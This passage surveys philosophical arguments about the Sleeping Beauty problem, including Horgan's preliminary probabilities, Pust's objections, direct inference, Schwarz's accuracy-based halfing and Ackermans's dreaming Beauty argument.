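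Pust could accept this verdict. Before the man fell asleep, he could wonder whether his friend would wake him that night, so he has an ordinary earlier credence to conditionalize. On Sunday, Beauty can wonder whether she will wake on Tuesday, but she can't yet consider the question she will later express as "Did the researchers wake me today?" The man can state his evidence in terms of a particular night, whereas Beauty's evidence counts against heads only when she states it in terms of "today".

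### What "today" contributes

In 2013 Pust raised a new objection, questioning whether preliminary probabilities as Horgan described them could support his argument. Pust contended that the most plausible account of degrees of support, when combined with any of the three major accounts of indexical thought (thought about "I", "here" or "now"), contradicts essential parts of Horgan's argument. The combination also had to constrain rational credence in a plausible way.

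Philosophers disagree about what a person believes when she believes "I woke up today". Russell mentions several possibilities. The sentence may express a different proposition each day, or a single proposition that is true on some days and false on others. Or its content may be a *centered proposition*, which concerns a person's place in the world as well as what the world is like.

The first of these views, in a simple form, shows how trouble might arise. When Beauty thinks "today" on Monday, she refers to Monday. "Today is Tuesday" then means that Monday is Tuesday, which is impossible, so heads-and-Tuesday again gets a preliminary probability of zero. "I am awakened today" means that she is awakened on Monday, which she already knew.

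This is incomplete, since Beauty doesn't know that the day she is thinking about is Monday. Horgan could say that her information supports statements only under the description she uses to think of them, in this case "today". But only someone who is thinking on a given day can think of it as "today", and anyone who is thinking is conscious. Pust's second step may then apply again.

Centered propositions look more favourable to Horgan. We can describe a world where the coin lands heads and pick out Beauty's place in it on Tuesday, whether or not she is awake then. It is harder to connect this place with what she should believe. If only places where somebody might be thinking get a preliminary probability, her sleeping Tuesday doesn't get one. Horgan therefore needs to give one to every place where she might be, awake or asleep, and a halfer has little reason to grant that.

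Russell thinks his own argument for 1/3 does not depend on the choice between these theories, because that argument concerns only what Beauty's evidence supports at one time. He may be right, but his argument starts from different information.

### Setting aside old information

Horgan and Mahtani offered a new argument for 1/3 in 2013 and claimed that it was immune to two objections Pust had made in 2008 to other thirder arguments. The new argument relies on their generalized conditionalization, in particular on what they call "synchronic conditionalization on old information".

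Horgan (2015), in *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II*, explained that the generalized rule extends the ordinary one in two ways. It allows for possibilities that arise only at the present moment, such as "today is Tuesday". It also lets someone set aside old evidence, work out preliminary probabilities without it, and then conditionalize on it.

Russell's argument, which also works at a single time, shows why it can help to set aside something other than the waking. Suppose a woman wakes up with no idea where she is or what day it is, and finds three index cards that she knows she can trust. From the first two she learns that it is Monday or Tuesday and that someone has tossed a fair coin, so each combination of coin and day has a probability of 1/4. From the third she learns that she does not wake on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. This rules out heads-and-Tuesday,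 and the other three combinations rise to 1/3 each.

Beauty knows everything that this woman knows. She learned it in a different order, but Russell holds that the order doesn't affect what the evidence supports. He relies on a principle that he calls Combined Evidence. If P<sub>E</sub>(H) is the credence in H that evidence E supports, then

P<sub>E1 and E2</sub>(H) = P<sub>E1</sub>(H | E2).

Here E1 is the fact that she woke today together with the first two cards, and E2 is the last card.

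Pust's seven-step argument fails at step 6 in this version. The woman is awake from the start, so she can be certain that she is conscious and still give heads-and-Tuesday a probability of 1/4. Being awake today rules out heads-and-Tuesday only for someone who knows the rule on the last card, and she has set that knowledge aside. Her preliminary probabilities are credences that a real person could have, so Russell's argument can work even if Pust is right about what probabilities are.

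Halfers can still question the last step. Russell reports a suggestion by Bernhard Salow that she learns more from the card than that one combination is false. She also learns how the researchers run the experiment, which might itself be relevant to the coin. Suppose she already knew that they wake her on both days after tails and on only one day after heads, and thought the heads waking equally likely to be on either day. A halfer would give heads 1/2 on either arrangement and split the other 1/2 evenly between the two tails days. Averaging over the two arrangements gives each combination of coin and day 1/4. If she then learns that the heads waking is on Monday, a halfer will say that the probability of heads is still 1/2.

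So a person can start by assigning 1/4 to each of the four possibilities, learn the rule, and end up at 1/2 without inconsistency. But the example assumes the halfer's answer for each arrangement, so it gives people who aren't already halfers no reason to accept 1/2. Russell judged that starting probabilities of this kind are not well motivated, but allowed that halfers might pursue the idea.

In *Beauty and Conditionalization* (2014), Pust raised several objections to Horgan and Mahtani's 2013 argument. Horgan maintained the following year that the objections did not undermine the argument, but he admitted that they showed a need for "several further elaborations of it", which he thought were plausible in their own right. This is the clearest concession in the exchange, though Horgan gave up none of his conclusions.

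The exchange did not settle whether synchronic updating is legitimate. Ackermans, a later thirder, used only diachronic conditionalization in his 2026 argument, partly to avoid the objections Pust raised in 2008, 2013 and 2014.

### The dispute over direct inference

Pust also attacked the argument from objective probabilities that Horgan published in 2008 with the other members of the Oscar Seminar. The argument relies on *direct inference*, which is reasoning from a general rate to the probability of a single case. If 5% of a factory's bulbs are faulty and one knows nothing else about a particular bulb from that factory, one should give it a 5% chance of being faulty. If one also knows that the bulb came from a machine with a 20% fault rate, one should use 20% instead, because the more specific rate defeats the less specific one.

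The seminar applied this rule to Beauty. On Sunday, she knows only that the present moment falls within a Sleeping Beauty experiment, and at such moments the rate of heads is 1/2. When she wakes, she also knows that she has just woken without remembering an earlier waking, and at those moments the rate of heads is 1/3. She should use the second rate because it is more specific.

Pust accepted both rates but proposed another, which leaves out the time. Half of all coin tosses in Sleeping Beauty experiments land heads. He argued that the preference for specific rates applies only when both rates are about the same set of things. The rate of 1/3 is about a moment, an experiment and a toss taken together, while his is about only an experiment and a toss, so the rate of 1/3 can't defeat his. He concluded that the two inferences defeat each other and that Beauty can't reach any answer by direct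 inference.

Paul Thorn replied in *Undercutting defeat via reference properties of differing arity* (2011) that this restriction gives the wrong result in ordinary cases. Suppose a cinema showed two films one day, a comedy to ninety people and a documentary to ten. Pat saw one of the films, and we know nothing else about Pat. Half of the films were documentaries, but only a tenth of the people who went saw one, so the probability that Pat saw the documentary is clearly 1/10. By Pust's standard, neither rate would defeat the other, since one is about films and the other is about people and films together.

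Thorn concluded that one should prefer the rate based on more of what one knows, regardless of how many things the rate is about. Horgan also returned to the subject in a later paper, *Direct Inference, Reichenbach's Principle, and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*.

Thorn's example is a strong objection to Pust's restriction, but it is less clear that Beauty's present waking is like Pat. The cinema showed both films, and all hundred people went. In a single run of the experiment, the coin lands only one way, and if it lands heads, the two wakings that would have followed tails never happen. We get a mixture of heads-wakings and tails-wakings like the mixture of people at the cinema only by counting over many experiments, and halfers deny that such a count determines what Beauty should believe in one.

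## Halfers who start from Sunday or doubt the Tuesday possibility

Horgan asks Beauty to work out the probability of heads from part of what she knows on Monday. A halfer can object that she already had a reasonable credence in heads on Sunday and should start from that. Schwarz made this objection in 2008, after defending 1/2 at the workshop where Horgan presented his argument.

### Deferring to Sunday

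According to Schwarz, Horgan overlooks that Beauty knows on Monday what she believed on Sunday. People should normally trust their earlier selves. Suppose a woman thought yesterday that if the next thing she heard was thunder, it would probably rain. If thunder is the next thing she hears, she should think that it will probably rain. On Sunday, Beauty was certain that the next thing she would learn was that the researchers had woken her. Her credence in heads was therefore 1/2 even on the supposition that she would learn this next, so it should still be 1/2 when she wakes.

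This works only if Beauty can assume she has learned nothing relevant since Sunday. If it is Tuesday, she was also awake on Monday, so Schwarz treated both wakings as direct successors of her Sunday state, which is natural enough if the drug returns her to that state. But on Sunday she was also certain that she would next wake on Monday. If she should trust her Sunday self about the coin, it is hard to see why she shouldn't trust her Sunday self about the day.

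Schwarz also objected to the preliminary probabilities themselves. He thought they belonged to someone who had forgotten everything she ever learned and had to relearn even the rules of the experiment. A sensible updating rule would start from Beauty's Sunday credences and revise them on new evidence, which again gives 1/2. He admitted that such a rule might hold her to her Sunday credence even if she had no direct evidence of what it was.

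The complaint about forgetting seems overstated, since Horgan lets Beauty keep the rules in mind, and his preliminary probability for heads is also 1/2. The difference is that Horgan divides this 1/2 between Monday and a Tuesday on which she is asleep. A rule that starts from Sunday covers only the times when she will next learn something, so it leaves out the Tuesday she sleeps through.

Schwarz would answer 1/2 if the question is what Beauty should believe when she updates her earlier beliefs sensibly. But after a remark by David Chalmers, he conceded that the answer might be 1/3 if the question is what Monday's evidence alone supports, at least in versions where she can't defer to her Sunday self. This is a significant concession to Horgan, whose argument is about what Beauty's evidence supports.

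### Certain that it is Monday

Hawley (2010), in *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*, accepted that Beauty should also trust her Sunday self about the day. Under his principle of *inertia*, someone whose mind is in order should keep her credence if she neither gains nor loses relevant evidence. Nothing happens to Beauty's mind before Monday night, so her credence in heads should still be 1/2. He also agreed with Elga that her credence in heads given that it is Monday should be 1/2. Both credences can be 1/2 only if Beauty wakes up certain that it is Monday, and Hawley concluded that she should.

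If the coin lands tails, Beauty will be just as certain on Tuesday that it is Monday, and she will be wrong. Hawley called this an optimistic policy. Her credences must be the same at both wakings, and he suggested that being right on Monday and possibly never wrong might be the best she can do.

This view is incompatible with Horgan's preliminary probabilities of 1/4 for each of the four possibilities. Waking doesn't rule out tails-and-Tuesday, so if that possibility began at 1/4, Beauty couldn't end up certain that it is Monday. Hawley also rejected Elga's even split between tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday. He thought Elga had shown at most that Beauty should divide her credence evenly if she gives some to each, not that she should give any to Tuesday.

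Hawley compared doubts about the day with doubts about whether one is dreaming. A vivid dream might feel just like waking life, but it is still rational to be certain that one is awake. The comparison is weak, because Beauty knows that a fair coin decides whether she will wake on Tuesday with Monday's beliefs. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) describes a wall that someone has either painted red or lit to look red, depending on a coin toss. A person who knows this can't be confident that the wall is red, even if it is.

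He also considers a Beauty who knows from the start that the coin landed tails. Hawley's policy would make her certain on both days that it is Monday. If we measure error by the squared distance between a credence and the truth, her error is 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, for a total of 1. With a credence of 1/2 in Monday, her error would be 1/4 each day, for a total of 1/2. Hawley acknowledged that the squared measure doesn't favour certainty. Some other measures do, and he was unsure which one to use.

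Hawley attacks Horgan's argument directly with an example in which a poster hangs on the outside of Beauty's door, where she can't see it from her room. If the coin lands tails, the poster stays up. If it lands heads, the researchers take it down at midnight on Monday and put it back 24 hours later, while she sleeps. Beauty knows the plan, saw the poster on Sunday, and, according to Hawley, remains certain that it is on the door. That certainty already rules out heads-and-Tuesday, so taking her waking into account changes nothing. He thought Horgan had no reason to set aside her certainty about the poster, since its being on the door doesn't entail that anyone has woken her.

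Horgan has a better answer than Hawley allowed. When Beauty wakes without knowing the day, she can't be sure that the poster is still up just because she saw it on Sunday. If certainties carried over from Sunday, she would also wake up certain that it was Sunday. She has to reason that the researchers take the poster down only on a day when she would be asleep, and that she is awake. Her certainty about the poster depends on her knowing that she is awake, so when Horgan sets aside that knowledge, he can set aside the certainty too.

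### Averaging or adding up accuracy

In his 2025 paper, Schwarz agreed that a reasoner with no risk of losing information would wake up certain that it was Monday. But Beauty faces that risk, because if the coin lands tails, the beliefs she forms on Monday morning will come back on Tuesday. Schwarz treated her as someone whose beliefs may split into two later copies, and proposed that she choose, from her Sunday standpoint, the updating rule that will make her later beliefs as accurate as possible. In an earlier post, *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, he remarked that he seemed to be alone in modelling the problem this way.

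The answer depends on how she counts the two copies. Let *h* be her credence in heads on waking, and measure error by squared distance again. After heads there is one waking, with an error of (1 − *h*)². After tails there are two, each with an error of *h*². If she averages the two tails errors, her expected error is

1/2 × (1 − *h*)² + 1/2 × *h*²,

which is smallest when *h* = 1/2. If she adds them up, it is

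1/2 × (1 − *h*)² + 1/2 × 2*h*²,

which is smallest when *h* = 1/3.

| Credence in heads | Expected error, averaging | Expected error, adding up |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 1/3 | 0.278 | 0.333 |

The same two answers follow from any "strictly proper" measure of accuracy, under which a person always expects her own credences to be more accurate than any alternative. If the researchers then tell Beauty that it is Monday, the best update raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3, so Schwarz is a Lewisian halfer.

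He preferred averaging because of cases where people split. In one such case, a man goes to sleep knowing that a machine will scan and destroy his body and rebuild it on one moon, and that it will build a second copy on another moon if a fair coin lands tails. Adding up would give each copy a credence of 2/3 in tails on waking. Someone undecided about a version of quantum mechanics on which people constantly split would likewise grow ever more confident of it without any relevant evidence. This is close to the presumptuous philosopher problem that Bostrom raised against SIA. It counts against adding up as a general rule, though a thirder may doubt that waking twice is the same as becoming two people.

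Schwarz had earlier said only that Monday's evidence might support 1/3, but he came to accept that it does. He called Horgan's 2004 paper the canonical formulation of the argument and agreed with Horgan, against Pust, that heads-and-Tuesday can have a positive probability even though Beauty is not awake then. He still answered 1/2, because he denied that people should always proportion their beliefs to their present evidence. Ordinary conditionalization doesn't require this either, since it makes new credences depend partly on old ones. Schwarz (2025) argued against the requirement in general in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*.

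Ackermans found that averaging gives different answers depending on details that seem irrelevant. In Schwarz's version, the researchers erase Beauty's memory only after tails. In Lewis's, they erase her memory of Monday after heads too, so she next wakes on Wednesday with only her Sunday beliefs to update. Heads then has two successors, as tails does, and averaging gives heads-and-Monday the same weight as each tails waking, so the answer becomes 1/3. In Elga's version, they erase her memory after every waking, which adds a Wednesday successor after tails, and the answer becomes 3/7.

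He also imagined a million wakings after tails, with the researchers telling Beauty the day on all but the first two. Averaging would make her about 99.9998% confident of heads whenever she didn't know the day. These results suggest that Schwarz's rule averages over too many wakings. Ackermans repaired it by averaging only over those that Beauty can't tell apart, which restores 1/2 in every version. He considers this the most plausible defence of Lewisian halfing.

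### A Beauty who dreams

Ackermans's own argument aims to refute Lewisian halfers using only principles they accept. He supposes that early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands, Beauty has a lucid dream in which she knows she is dreaming and reasons as well as ever. She can't tell from the dream which day it is. On some days the researchers wake her after the dream.

While dreaming, she has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. Lewis must agree, since he thought that even waking told her nothing relevant. She should also give some credence to heads-and-Tuesday. Her credence in heads-and-Monday, *x*, is therefore less than 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out heads-and-Tuesday and conditionalizes:

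P(heads) = *x* / (*x* + 1/2).

Her resulting credence in heads is below 1/2 whenever *x* is. If *x* is 0.4, for example, it falls to about 0.44. If the two days are equally likely and independent of the coin, *x* is 1/4 and her credence is 1/3. Beauty now actually holds the credences that Horgan asked her to work out after waking.

A halfer could keep *x* at 1/2 only by saying that Beauty is certain, in the dream, that it is not Tuesday after heads. Hawley could say this, since he could hold that she is certain in the dream that it is Monday. A Lewisian halfer can't, because Beauty would then learn nothing when the researchers told her the day, and her credence in heads would not rise to 2/3.

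Pust's seven-step objection of 2008 fails here because a dreaming Beauty is conscious without knowing whether the researchers will wake her today. Someone can therefore have the evidence that Horgan wanted to isolate. Ackermans's 2024 paper *Sleeping Beauty* makes this reply step by step.

But because Ackermans uses earlier credences, he faces a later objection that doesn't apply to Horgan's method. In 2012 Pust argued that nobody can conditionalize earlier credences on a new indexical belief, because they could not have had that belief at the earlier time. If "today is Monday", thought at 1:05, expresses something that one can think only at 1:05, then one had no credence in it at 1:00.

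Ackermans replied that "today" can refer to a whole day. The day stays the same between the dream and the waking, and Beauty knows this because she dreams every morning. She can wonder in her dream whether the researchers will wake her today and later learn that they have. Even if each such thought lasts only a moment, people must be able to carry their knowledge forward, or someone who knew at 1:00 that it was Monday would have lost that knowledge by 1:01. Beauty could then ask what credence she would have had in the dream if she had learned there that the researchers would wake her, and adopt it now.

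*A double-halfer embarrassment* (Ackermans 2025) added that several philosophers have worked out plausible rules for updating on indexical evidence. Ackermans thought that if the main theories of indexical belief make such updating impossible, we should look for a better theory. The reply is convincing for two moments on the same day, but it doesn't extend to Beauty's Sunday credences.

### Does dreaming change the problem?

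Thirders had tried similar comparisons before. In Dorr's version, Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands. After tails, she gets the usual drug on Monday. After heads, she gets a weaker one that only delays her memories, so on Tuesday they return after a minute. When she first wakes, she gives each combination of coin and day a credence of 1/4. If a minute passes and no memories return, she rules out heads-and-Tuesday, and her credence in heads becomes 1/3. Dorr held that a minute's delay could make no difference to the original problem. Arntzenius argued from a similar case in which, as Hawley describes it, Beauty wakes on Tuesday after heads and soon has a strange experience that tells her the day and the result.

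Darren Bradley accepted Dorr's answer for the variant but denied that it carried over to the original problem. In his 2003 note *Sleeping Beauty*, he pointed out that Dorr's Beauty might have found out for certain that the coin landed heads. The return of her memories would have proved it, so their failure to return is evidence for tails. In the original problem, she cannot find this out during the experiment, so she gets no such evidence.

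Ackermans's case avoids this difference, since a dreaming Beauty who doesn't wake on Tuesday never finds that out. Bradley's objection could be restated as a general rule that people may conditionalize on something only if they could also have learned that it was false. Ackermans tested this rule with another example. You don't know which day of June it is, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads on any day but June 1, you will die in five seconds. Five seconds later, you are still alive. You could never have learned that you had died, yet you should now be fairly sure of tails, and conditionalizing puts heads at 1/31. To save Lewisian halfing, you would need a rule that moved all the credence from the excluded heads days to heads on June 1, leaving heads at 1/2.

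The dreaming case is also closer to the original, since neither Elga nor Lewis ruled out dreams. But it works only if the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday even after heads. If they erase it only after tails, as in Schwarz's version, a Beauty dreaming on Tuesday after heads would remember Monday. A dreaming Beauty with no memory of Monday could therefore rule out heads-and-Tuesday before she woke, and she would learn nothing new by waking. Ackermans acknowledges that his argument doesn't apply to this version.

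A halfer might still say that 1/3 is the right credence for a Beauty who dreams and 1/2 for one who doesn't. Ackermans answers that dreams on both mornings give her no evidence about the coin. If the same evidence always permits the same credences, both Beauties should have the same credence. A Beauty who hasn't dreamed can also work out what her credence would have been if she had dreamed, and he asks why she shouldn't adopt it.

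This reply is strong against Lewis, who argued from what counts as relevant evidence, but weaker against Schwarz, who rejects the premise that evidence alone settles what one should believe. Schwarz had already distinguished Dorr's and Arntzenius's variants from the original on other grounds. In the variants, Beauty's updated beliefs occur twice however the coin lands, so averaging gives 1/4 to each possibility and then 1/3 for heads. In his version of the original, they occur twice only after tails.

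Ackermans's repaired rule lets a halfer say the same about dreams, since it gives 1/2 without them and 1/3 with them. (His paper prints 1/2 for the dreaming case too, but its figures give 1/3.) He doubts that this is enough for halfers, because if accuracy is what matters, Beauty should also care about her credences after she hears that it is Monday. He calculated that her best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42 if these later credences get equal weight and inaccuracy is measured by squared error. The exact figure depends on both choices, but the result shows that a halfer who relies on accuracy also has to explain why only the first waking moments count.

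### Why double halfers escape

The dreaming argument requires Beauty to conditionalize on the news that the researchers have woken her today. Lewisian halfers can hardly object, because they let her conditionalize on the equally self-locating news that it is Monday. Double halfers already deny that she should conditionalize on the day. They can say that her credence in heads is 1/2 in the dream, after waking and after learning the day. Ackermans accepts that his 2026 argument doesn't refute them.

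These halfers still need a rule to replace conditionalization. Some use the *halfer rule*, on which self-locating evidence changes the balance between heads and tails only if it rules out every place Beauty might be in one kind of world. Waking leaves heads-and-Monday open, so heads stays at 1/2. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) argues against this rule. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days, sees a separate fair coin toss each day, and on Tuesday remembers nothing of Monday. Seeing heads rules out only two tails, so the rule leaves the other three outcomes equally likely. She would then be 2/3 confident that the two tosses differ, although the toss she hasn't seen is fair and independent of the one she has.

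Michael Titelbaum raised a problem that doesn't depend on the halfer rule. In his version, the researchers toss a second coin on Tuesday that has no effect on Beauty, and she must decide when she wakes how confident to be that *today's* coin lands heads. A halfer who divides the probability of tails evenly between the days gets 1/2 from heads-and-Monday and 1/8 from its being Tuesday and the second coin landing heads, for a total of 5/8. A thirder gets 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. This is especially awkward for double halfers, who rejected Lewis's view largely to avoid giving a fair coin a better than even chance of heads. Pust replied in 2023 that thirders have a parallel difficulty, since they know the chance of heads on Monday's toss is 1/2 but give it a probability of 1/3. Ackermans answered that thirders have a reason to do this, because waking today is evidence against heads on Monday's toss. Double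 halfers can't give that answer, since they deny that waking is evidence about Monday's toss.
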